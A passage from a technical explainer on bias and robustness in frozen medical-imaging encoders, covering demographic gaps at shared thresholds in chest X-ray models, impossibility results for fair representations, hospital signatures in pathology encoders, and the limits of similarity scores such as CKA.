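| B | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0, 10, 20, 35, 45 |

In each group, the patient with the disease has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88 for both. Suppose the hospital treats any score of 50 or more as positive. In group A, the readout misses no sick patients and gives two false alarms. In group B, it misses two of the five sick patients and gives no false alarms. The errors differ because the scores in group B are 20 points lower, which doesn't affect the order within the group. A threshold of 30 for group B would give both groups the same error rates.

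Something similar happens with real X-rays. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout for each of 13 findings on each of nine frozen encoders, including Rad-DINO, giving 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80 percent of positive validation images. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant difference between race groups. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall. The last column compares the groups with the highest and lowest false-alarm rates.

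| Test patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Median false-alarm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 40 | 70 | 117 | 21 points |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0 | 0 | 107 | 12 points |
| CheXpert only | 0 | 0 | 54 | 6 points |

CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. The racial makeup of patients differs between the two hospitals, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races. Encoders can also detect which hospital an image came from. For both reasons, an evaluator should report results for each hospital separately.

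The evidence on missed diagnoses is weaker than that on false alarms, since no difference in sensitivity was significant within either hospital. But groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed diagnoses. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models detected a median of 50 percent of findings in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70 percent in White patients.

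The zeros for AUROC don't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. The median AUROC difference in MIMIC-CXR was 0.060, but a difference typically had to be about 0.082 for a test to detect it, so the tests could miss a moderate gap.

Whether evaluators treat images or patients as independent also matters, because one patient may have many X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. When they treated every image as independent, they still found a statistically significant difference in false-alarm rates 52 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent level. When they resampled whole patients instead, they found one 5.2 percent of the time.

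### Does the diagnosis use the encoded information?

A more direct test is to remove the information and see what changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 patient characteristics, using six encoders and ten findings from MIMIC-CXR. For each one, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic, retrained the diagnostic readout and measured the drop in AUROC.

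| Characteristic | AUROC of probe | Average drop in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read than sex or race but mattered far more for diagnosis. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding in the patient records explained about half of the variation in the size of the drop.

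Gaps in AUROC between race groups averaged 0.069, far more than the 0.0015 drop from removing race. Some of that gap may be noise, since Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a median difference of 0.046 between the best and worst of four race groups in their MIMIC-CXR test. The comparison is also flawed because diagnostic AUROC might hardly change if removing race only shifted one group's scores up or down. Such a shift could still greatly affect who gets a diagnosis at a shared threshold.

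In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed linear information about sex, race and age together from two encoders, then trained small neural networks on CheXpert. Using fixed thresholds, they measured underdiagnosis, the share of images with disease that the model labels "no finding". The table gives the difference in this share between each group and a reference group, before and after removal.

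| Comparison | BiomedCLIP | Rad-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, against the largest age group | 16.7 → 5.4 points | 13.6 → 10.1 points |
| Black patients, against White patients | 9.5 → 4.4 points | 10.6 → 9.6 points |

Diagnostic gaps between men and women stayed near zero throughout, although sex was the easiest characteristic to predict from the encoders' representations. Removing demographic information from the representations narrowed the gaps between age groups but did little to narrow the racial gaps in Rad-DINO. Its effect on the racial gaps in BiomedCLIP was uncertain, since the confidence interval for the change includes zero. Removal lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

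These results come from three training runs per encoder. The removal was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still identify sex from Rad-DINO's representation with an AUROC of 0.994, and race with 0.666. The remaining race gap could therefore depend on information that linear removal left in place. But Lotfinia and colleagues' results make it doubtful that learned race features are the main cause. With an untrained, randomly initialized encoder, the false-alarm gap between races within hospitals was 9.3 points, almost the same as the public encoders' median of 9.2. Pretraining on equal numbers of images from each race group didn't reduce the gap.

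Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) see a closer link between encoding and fairness. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, they examined disease models in radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology, and concluded that encoding demographic attributes leads to fairness gaps. They also found that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) suggest checking the link for each task by measuring whether fairness changes with the strength of encoding. Checking each task is sensible because the evidence for age in BiomedCLIP and the evidence for sex point in opposite directions.

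### The chest-drain test

Models can also use shortcuts unrelated to demographics. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A model that relies on drains can score well by identifying patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested this in six encoders trained to match X-rays with text. These models diagnose by comparing the image's vector with the vectors for two phrases, such as "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", so they need no trained readout. The team compared performance on two sets of images, one in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and one in which none did.

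Five of the six models detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) better when drains were present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than chance in a separate test. This suggests the models used the drains, though patients with drains might also have larger collapses that are easier to see. Comparing the same image with and without the drain would separate the two explanations.

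The demographic results resemble those for Rad-DINO. Small neural networks could predict race from all six encoders' representations, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.80, and sex, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.97. Linear probes predicted race no better than chance for some encoders, and two-dimensional plots of the representations showed no clear pattern for any attribute, so an evaluator who relied on the plots would have wrongly concluded that the information was absent. Diagnostic performance varied with age but was generally more even across sex and race, except for Asian patients, for whom there were few positive cases.

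Gupta and colleagues changed the readout on one encoder, while Sourget and colleagues compared different encoders without training a diagnostic readout. Neither study tested whether error rates were unequal at a clinical threshold, but Sourget and colleagues found that all six models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Three of the models gave probabilities that were nearly all close to 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5, a small shift in one group's scores could change many of its diagnoses.

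### What a representation can guarantee

Since one encoder may support many diagnoses, it would be convenient to make its representation fair once for all of them. Whether this is possible depends on the definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires a readout to give positive answers at the same rate in each group. Equalised odds requires both its rate of missed cases and its rate of false alarms to be equal across groups.

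A representation can guarantee demographic parity. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, prove that if the representation carries no information about group membership, every readout satisfies it. For a readout that gives a positive answer to representation z with probability h(z), the rate of positive answers in group s is

Σ_z h(z) P(z | s).

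If P(z | s) is the same for every group, the sum is too. This guarantee holds only for the population in which the representation is independent of the group, so it may fail at another clinic where different people come for scans.

Demographic parity is also a poor goal when disease rates differ. In Glocker and colleagues' sample of MIMIC-CXR, 27 percent of scans from White patients and 16 percent of scans from Black patients showed pleural effusion. A perfect detector would violate demographic parity by 11 points. To flag 27 percent of scans in both groups while catching every case, a detector would have to wrongly flag 13 percent of the scans without effusion from Black patients.

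A group-free representation doesn't guarantee equalised odds either. Suppose half of each group is sick, and the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for sick patients in group A and for healthy patients in group B. The bit is 1 for half of each group, so it doesn't help predict group membership. A readout that treats 1 as "sick" is always right in group A and always wrong in group B.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, show that the problem is general. They consider two tasks, such as detecting two diseases, in the same population with two groups. The tasks give some people different labels, and for at least one task the share of positive cases differs between the groups. The theorem holds that no representation can meet all three of these conditions:

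1. Every possible readout satisfies equalised odds for the first task.
2. Every possible readout satisfies equalised odds for the second task.
3. Some readout is perfectly accurate for the first task, and some readout is perfectly accurate for the second.

To see why, call the two perfect readouts f and g. Since every readout must be fair for both tasks, f must be fair when judged by g's labels, and g must be fair when judged by f's. Within each group, let S, T, U and V be the shares of people with each combination of labels:

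| | g = 1 | g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | T | S |
| f = 0 | U | V |

f has a false-alarm rate of S/(S + V) and a miss rate of U/(U + T) when judged by g's labels. g has a false-alarm rate of U/(U + V) and a miss rate of S/(S + T) when judged by f's labels. Equalised odds requires each of these four fractions to be the same in both groups. The fractions determine the ratios between S, T, U and V, and the four shares add up to 1, so each share must also be the same in both groups. The rate of the first disease, S + T, and the rate of the second, T + U, are then the same in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that at least one rate differs.

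Lechner and colleagues omit one exception to the theorem. If one task is the exact opposite of the other, T and V are zero and all four fractions equal 1, whatever the disease rates are.

The conflict comes from requiring every readout to be fair, including ones no sensible hospital would use. For example, if effusion were unrelated to some second disease within each group, using a perfect effusion detector to diagnose the second disease would give false alarms for 27 percent of scans from White patients without that disease and 16 percent of scans from Black patients without it. A perfect readout used for its own task makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalised odds. The theorem therefore leaves open fair diagnosis of both diseases, although it rules out certifying a representation as fair for every possible use.

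Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, offer a weaker guarantee for tasks that nobody has specified in advance. It depends on two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, α, is the largest difference between two groups in the rate of positive answers that any readout can produce. The second, β, measures how poorly the representation separates positive from negative cases of the task, so that the best readout has a balanced accuracy of 1 − β/2. Seven measures of unfairness, including the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds, are then at most

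C × max(α, β),

where C depends on the measure, the sizes of the groups and their rates of positive cases.

This approach gives up exact fairness, and it covers only tasks that the representation supports well. Shen and colleagues consider the second limitation small because nobody is likely to deploy an inaccurate readout. The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same. When the rates of positive cases differ between groups, α and β can't both be zero, so a designer has to trade one against the other.

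For an encoder like Rad-DINO, the guarantee would be too weak to be useful. If no readout can separate two groups by more than α, the AUROC for telling them apart is at most 1 − (1 − α)²/2. The linear probe identifies Black patients with an AUROC of 0.893, so α must be at least 0.54. Some readout could therefore return positive results for Black patients at a rate 54 percentage points higher than for everyone else. That readout would be a race detector. A pneumonia readout on the same encoder might have a much smaller gap, but it would have to be tested directly to find out.

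Training a representation to be fair doesn't remove the need for such tests. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that fair representation learning has fundamental limits when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and doubt that it suits settings where accuracy is critical. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tests supposedly fair representations on tasks whose labels weren't used in training. On health insurance data, when the new task was only weakly related to the training label, readouts from these representations could have larger demographic parity gaps than readouts from a representation trained without a fairness method.

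## Pathology encoders: hospital differences and diagnostic errors

Chest X-ray encoders can encode a patient's race without a diagnosis depending on it. Tissue-slide encoders can similarly encode the hospital a slide came from, because every laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way. This leaves differences in the images and in the vectors that encoders compute from them. Researchers have measured how strong these differences are and, more recently, whether they change diagnoses.

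### From slide to diagnosis

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue, usually stained with two dyes that turn cell nuclei purple and the rest pink. A scan of one slide can exceed a billion pixels, too many for an encoder to process at once, so diagnostic software works in steps:

1. Cut the scan into small square patches and discard the empty background.
2. Run a frozen encoder on each patch to get a vector.
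3. Combine the patch vectors into a single vector for the slide.
4. Use a readout to predict the diagnosis from that vector.

The training data usually have one label per slide, so the third step has to find the patches relevant to that label. A common method, ABMIL, learns how much weight to give each patch and takes the weighted average. TransMIL uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to relate the patches to one another before combining them.

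Differences between hospitals' slides are sometimes visible to the naked eye. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show patches from Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides, in which one Dutch hospital's tissue is markedly more purple than another's. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, tested 20 encoders and reported that a readout could identify the hospital from the encoders' vectors with 88 to 98 percent accuracy.

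### The robustness index

A high score on that test shows that the signature is present, but not how it compares with the disease. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a comparison based on near neighbours. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar vectors. They then calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital,

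with both counts added up over all patches. Above 1, cancer type outweighs hospital among near neighbours.

Suppose a breast-cancer patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 1 |
| Another cancer | 3 | 2 |

Five neighbours share its cancer type and seven share its hospital, so its index would be 5/7, or 0.71.

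The dataset had 2,000 patches from five hospitals and tissue suppliers, covering five cancer types. Of the ten encoders tested, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow both had 0.93. Phikon-v2 had 0.74, lower than the 0.84 for Phikon, the older encoder it was meant to improve on.

Even random vectors would have an index of about 1 in this dataset, because a randomly chosen neighbour would match a patch's cancer type about 21 percent of the time and its hospital equally often.

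Phikon-v2 looks better when judged by ordinary accuracy. A linear readout of its vector identified the cancer type of 83 percent of patches, compared with 79 percent for a shorter version of Virchow2's vector. Phikon-v2 also identified the hospital 99.3 percent of the time. Three of the five hospitals did not supply every cancer type, so recognizing the hospital could help a readout guess the cancer. De Jong and colleagues therefore doubt that such accuracy would carry over to new hospitals.

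They also looked at what caused errors in cancer-type prediction. When a nearest-neighbour readout misclassified a patch, they checked which hospitals the neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from. They did this for breast and colon cancer, for which all five hospitals supplied patches. If hospitals made no difference, one in five of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own hospital. The share was higher for every encoder, and over 95 percent for Phikon-v2's closest neighbours.

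A linear readout could in principle avoid using the hospital signature, but it was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour readout got wrong because of their hospital. This is weaker evidence that the signature causes errors, since ambiguous patches are hard for any readout to classify. Neither result shows how many errors would disappear if the encoder did not represent hospital differences.

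### PathoROB and its revised index

BIFOLD and its partners published a larger benchmark, PathoROB, in June 2026. It has about 100,000 patches from 34 hospitals, and a new version of the index that counts only neighbours that match a patch in one respect:

revised index = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and OS is the number with another diagnosis from the same hospital. For the patch above, this is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The change matters because neighbours that match in both respects pull the original index towards 1. If the patch had 40 of them instead of 4, the original index would rise from 0.71 to 0.95, while the revised one would stay at 0.25.

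The revised index runs from 0 to 1, so its values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 encoders.

Grisi and colleagues found a problem with this version too. On Camelyon, the index uses only the 11 nearest neighbours, and for most patches none of these is of either informative type. Only 10 to 46 percent of patches contributed to the score, and different patches contributed for different encoders. Their alternative searches outward from each patch until it has found five neighbours of each type, then compares the average distances:

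margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

A patch has a negative margin when patches from the same hospital with a different diagnosis are closer to it than patches from other hospitals with the same diagnosis. On Camelyon, the share of patches with a negative margin ranged from 9 to 99 percent across encoders.

### Strengthening the link between hospital and label

Training rewards a readout for using the hospital signature only if the hospital helps predict the label in the training data. This is often the case, for example when a specialist centre supplies most of the malignant slides. BIFOLD describes a model that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. If all hospitals supply the same mix of cases, the signature doesn't help predict the diagnosis, however easy it is to detect. An evaluator therefore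 has to vary the link between hospital and label to find out whether an encoder is vulnerable.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, did this for slide-level diagnosis. They used six frozen encoders and four yes-or-no tasks in skin, breast and lung cancer, with slides from two hospitals for each task. They kept the number of training slides fixed and changed only which hospital supplied which diagnosis. Cramér's V measures the strength of the link:

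V = √( χ² / (M × min(classes − 1, hospitals − 1)) ), with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

M is the number of training slides. O is the actual number of slides for each combination of diagnosis and hospital, and E is the number to expect if the two were unrelated. Here are three possible training sets of 100 slides:

| Hospital A, malignant | Hospital A, benign | Hospital B, malignant | Hospital B, benign | V |
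|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

In the second row, each E is 25 and each O differs from it by 15. This gives χ² = 4 × 15²/25 = 36, and V = √(36/100) = 0.6.

Carretero and colleagues trained at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The test slides always had V = 0, so a readout that relied entirely on the hospital would have a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. They summarized each series by the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, which they call AUCC:

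AUCC = Σ (Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁) × (accuracyₜ + accuracyₜ₋₁) / 2.

Because V runs from 0 to 1, the AUCC is the average accuracy over that range, so it mixes accuracy with robustness. An encoder whose accuracy falls from 90 to 88, 84, 76 and finally 54 percent as V rises has an AUCC of 80, and so does one that stays at 80 percent throughout. A hospital with a balanced training set would prefer the first, so an evaluator should report the curve as well as the area.

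### Did the representation measures predict the damage?

Before training any readouts, Carretero and colleagues used the plain average of each slide's patch vectors to rank the encoders by two measures, the robustness index and how tightly slides from the same hospital cluster. CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders trained on images with text, ranked best on both. The table compares these rankings with average AUCC over the four tasks.

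| Encoder | Robustness of the representation | AUCC, ABMIL | AUCC, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | Top two | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| KEEP | Top two | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Virchow2 | Middle | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | Middle | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-Optimus-1 | Second lowest | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Kaiko | Lowest | 67.3 | 65.3 |

The averages agree well with the representation measures, but no correlation between those measures and the loss of accuracy is reported, and individual tasks don't always fit the pattern. With ABMIL, for example, KEEP had the lowest AUCC of all six encoders on the lymph-node task, at 54.8. That is so close to chance that KEEP may have done badly even without a shortcut, a weakness that a measure of hospital signatures couldn't detect.

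The method of combining patches also changed the results. ABMIL did better than TransMIL for five of the six encoders, and its average across all six was 1.2 points higher, but the differences on individual tasks were much larger. On the lymph-node task, CONCH scored 79.1 with ABMIL and 66.2 with TransMIL. On the skin task, KEEP ranked fifth with ABMIL and first with TransMIL. A hospital choosing an encoder would need to test it with the combining method it plans to use.

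Grisi and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the index, though for single patches. They trained linear readouts on 20 encoders while raising V from 0 to 1, and measured how much of the above-chance accuracy was lost. In a two-way task, a fall from 60 to 50 percent is a complete loss, while a fall from 95 to 79.2 percent is a loss of 35 percent. Across three datasets, the revised index had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 with the accuracy that encoders retained. Their own margin did about as well, at 0.88 to 0.93, but its correlation was only 0.64 to 0.85 on patches from new hospitals.

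This seems to conflict with the chest X-ray results, where a race probe was a poor guide to diagnostic gaps. But the index measures how much the hospital dominates the distances between vectors, while a linear probe measures only whether the information is present. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) used linear probes to identify the scanner from blood-cell images. The probes succeeded so consistently across 11 encoders that their scores had almost no correlation (−0.09) with the drop in performance on other datasets. The tests also differ, since Grisi and colleagues deliberately created the shortcut that the index is supposed to predict.

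### New hospitals without a shortcut

A signature can also cause errors when the readout has learned no shortcut. A readout trained only on slides from one hospital can't use the hospital to predict the label, but another hospital's staining may shift the vectors of its slides towards the malignant side of the threshold. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. AUROC stayed largely stable while the predicted probabilities shifted, which could change diagnoses at a fixed threshold.

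An evaluator therefore needs both a test on unseen hospitals and one that varies V. Artificially changing images can help identify the cause of a failure. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) applied eleven realistic kinds of change to images and found that mid-sized encoders were at least as robust as larger ones.

### Correcting vectors without retraining the encoder

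If staining shifts all of a hospital's vectors by about the same amount, subtracting the hospital's average vector should remove most of the signature without labels or changes to the encoder.

Correcting the encoder's vectors for differences between institutions worked well in Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026), *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*. They trained linear readouts at one institution to grade how strongly tissue patches stain for a protein, then tested them at another. With the encoder UNI, the average F1 over the three grades was 0.566 without correction. Matching the two institutions' average vectors raised it to 0.677, and also matching the spread of each number in the vectors raised it to 0.686. Two standard methods of correcting the colours in the images gave 0.568 and 0.437.

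The benefit was much smaller for whole-slide diagnosis. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) used 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals, training on four and testing on the fifth. Subtracting each hospital's average raised the AUROC of their own combining method from 0.820 to 0.827, a difference that could be chance. AUROC doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores, but balanced accuracy didn't reliably improve either. With another combining method, it fell from 76.3 to 75.0 percent. Training on four hospitals may already have made the readouts less sensitive to some variation, so the correction had less to fix. As in Carretero and colleagues' study, the combining method mattered. Simple max pooling, which keeps only the strongest responses among the patches, reached 0.855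 with the same correction, compared with 0.837 for the team's more elaborate design.

Subtracting each hospital's average can also remove information about the disease. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for malignant slides and 0 for benign ones, with no hospital signature. In the training set with V = 1, the average is 1 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B, so every slide has the value 0 after subtraction. With V = 0.6, the hospital averages are 0.8 and 0.2, and subtracting them shrinks the difference between the malignant and benign averages from 1 to 0.64.

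This problem may help explain Carretero and colleagues' results with ComBat, which adjusts the average and spread of each number for each hospital while trying to preserve biological differences. ComBat lowered AUCC in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, combining method and task, with an average change of −0.63 points. It usually helped on the lymph-node task but lowered AUCC in 11 of 12 combinations on one of the breast-cancer tasks. BIFOLD is more positive about such corrections, reporting that they substantially reduce but do not eliminate the risk of hospital-driven errors.

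A correction can also reduce scanner differences without evidence of its effect on diagnosis. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) estimate a scanner's effect from other regions of the same slide. Their method reduced the distance between vectors for the same tissue on different scanners by 16 to 39 percent, but they tested its effect on grading only in simulated data.

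Retraining the encoder has given more consistent gains. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) raised the average revised index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87, and their average score on 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6. *Contrastive fine-tuning* also improved the index and slide-level AUROC for all seven of its encoders, although it used the index to choose checkpoints.

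However, improvement in the index poorly predicted improvement in slide-level scores. In Filiot and colleagues' results, Phikon-v2's index rose by 0.34 and GenBio-PathFM's by only 0.03, yet their slide-level scores rose by 1.7 and 1.8 points. Those slide-level tasks did not vary the link between hospital and label, so they could not measure how much better the retrained encoders resist a shortcut.

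## Similarity scores and agreement between retrained models

If a hospital replaces its current pathology encoder with one of the retrained ones, some slides may get a different diagnosis. The same can happen when a developer retrains an encoder on newer data or repeats the same training with a different random seed. In each case, someone has to decide whether one encoder can replace the other without changing outcomes. A similarity score between the two sets of vectors looks like an easy way to decide, because it needs no labels and no readout.

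### Three ways to compare representations

Two encoders rarely store the same thing in the same position, so comparing their representations number by number usually doesn't make sense. Similarity scores instead compare how the encoders arrange the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 50 measures that compare networks by their representations or their outputs. Three of the representation measures are especially common.

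Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each of two encoders, it makes a table of the similarities between the vectors for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two tables. Procrustes distance treats each representation as a cloud of points, rotates and reflects one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining distance.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarities between inputs. Let each row of X and Y hold the two encoders' vectors for the same input, after subtracting the average of each column. The usual linear version is

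CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two representations are equivalent.

The codes for a and b from the first section show what this score can miss. Let X hold both numbers, with variances of 100 and 1, and let Y hold only a. Divided by the number of inputs, XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, YᵀY is 100, and XᵀY has the entries 100 and 0. Therefore

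CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995.

The decision depends only on b, which Y has lost. The table compares the two possible replacements for the full representation.

| Replacement | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance per input | Lowest decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only a | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keeps only b | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |

Both scores are better for the replacement that can't support the decision. The Procrustes distances equal the reconstruction errors in the first section, and both are misleading because a varies more than b.

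Even a perfect score doesn't mean that the old readout will still work. Suppose a retrained encoder stores the pair as (b, a) instead of (a, b). CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, because neither changes when the points are rotated or reflected. But a readout that acts when the second number is positive now responds to a instead of b. The user has to retrain the readout or translate the new vectors into the old arrangement. Model stitching, another method in the survey, tests such a translation by training a small layer to convert one model's vectors for use in the later layers of another, then measuring the combined model's accuracy.

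### Whether similarity predicts behaviour

Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one generally can't expect similarity between representations to correlate with similarity between outputs. If two models behave very differently and their final layers don't account for the difference, their representations must differ somewhere. But models with different representations can behave alike, and a similarity score may be high only because the measure doesn't detect differences that affect behavior.

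The survey describes a 2021 study in which Ding and colleagues changed the random seed of language and image models, removed directions from their representations, or tested them on out-of-distribution inputs, then checked whether similarity scores changed along with accuracy. Procrustes distance generally tracked accuracy better than CKA did. When they removed directions, CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. In another study, Hayne and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers and found that Procrustes distance and CKA both tracked behaviour better than scores based on canonical correlations, which measure the correlation between the best-correlated weighted sums of the two representations.

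ReSi, a later benchmark that builds on the survey, tested more than 20 similarity scores on image, text and graph models. It compared the scores with two models' difference in accuracy, their disagreement (the share of inputs on which their predictions differ) and their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. No score was consistently best. The overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two models had the best average rank for predicting divergence, but its rank ranged from 1 to 18 across models and datasets. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the benchmark's top-ranked score will work for a new encoder.

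CKA can also change greatly without a change in behaviour. Davari and colleagues took two identical representations and moved the vector of a single input in one of them. This brought CKA almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. They also altered several layers of a network to produce CKA values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on its behaviour.

One input can greatly lower linear CKA without changing any predictions. Suppose 1,000 inputs have vectors of 100 uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1, and we move one typical vector away from the rest in a copy of this representation. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches √100/999, or about 0.01, even though the other 999 vectors are identical. This happens because the distant point accounts for nearly all of the variance in the copy. If the vector moves away from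 the boundary between two classes, no prediction changes.

Similarity scores also depend on the choice of inputs. Similar images tend to have similar vectors in the early layers of any network, trained or not. As a result, two randomly initialized networks can have higher RSA and CKA scores than two networks trained for the same task.

High similarity is especially weak evidence of safety. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that a small change in a model's representations does not show that its safety training is intact.

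### CKA as average agreement between readouts

The best defence of these scores is that they do measure something about decisions, averaged over many of them. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove this for linear readouts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a target, meaning a value for each input that a readout should predict.
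2. For each representation, find the linear readout whose outputs best line up with the target, subject to a penalty on large weights.
3. Multiply the two readouts' outputs for each input and add up the products. The sum is large when the readouts agree.
4. Average this sum over many random targets, whose values are uncorrelated between inputs and have equal variance.
5. Divide by the corresponding averages for each representation compared with itself, so that the score can't exceed 1.

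The result is exactly linear CKA. In the example with a and b, only two targets contribute to the average. The table gives the mean product of the readouts' outputs per input, with both targets scaled to a variance of 1.

| Target | Full representation with itself | Code for a with itself | Full representation with code for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

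The normalized average is 10,000 / √(10,001 × 10,000), or 0.99995 again. This is correct as an average, but the agreement on b is zero. Penalizing only the weights makes a readout's outputs larger for targets that vary more in the representation, so a counts 10,000 times as much as b in the average.

Other penalties produce other known scores. Penalizing the size of the outputs instead of the weights gives a score based on canonical correlations. The two parts then count equally, and the codes for a and b both score 0.71. That removes the bias towards a, but it still doesn't identify the code that supports the decision. The ridge regression penalty, which falls on both the outputs and the weights, gives a distance called GULP. When a replacement leaves out a direction, the square of this distance grows by the amount in Deshpande's formula for sparse autoencoders.

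Harvey and colleagues also show that a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the best linear readouts will be close on average. The reverse holds only when most of the variance lies in a few directions, so Procrustes distance is the stricter test, though it still measures only average agreement between readouts.

For one known decision, the evaluator can skip step 4 and use the actual target, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons that start from a specific hypothesis. They also give formulas for the targets with the most and the least agreement. When there are more inputs than numbers in each vector, the lowest agreement can never be above zero, because there is always some target that neither readout can fit. This limits its use for safety. Even the single-target version compares scores before a threshold is applied, so two readouts can agree closely and still lead to different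 decisions in borderline cases.

Similarity between representations is also not enough for choosing what to train on next. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, considers a model whose output layer is about to learn a new task. Each example changes that layer by the product of the example's representation and the error in the output. Two tasks can therefore have identical representations and still need unrelated changes. Sweeney proves that no formula based on CKA alone can determine how well the changes for two tasks align.

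In one experiment, a language model classified texts by producing a label word, and only the choice of label words differed between tasks, so the representations were identical. Representation similarity identified the best source of training data 20 percent of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors did so 66.7 percent of the time. Sweeney says that CKA can be a reasonable guide under favourable conditions.

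### The critique from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use the same scores to decide whether an artificial network resembles part of a brain. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue that the scores do not capture how individual units are organized. They trained two groups of 20 small networks to recognize handwritten digits. One group was ordinary, and the other was trained with an extra loss term that made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike. Both groups were about 98.5 percent accurate. The first four rows of the table give each group's similarity to the ordinary networks.

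| Measure | Ordinary networks | Modified networks | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
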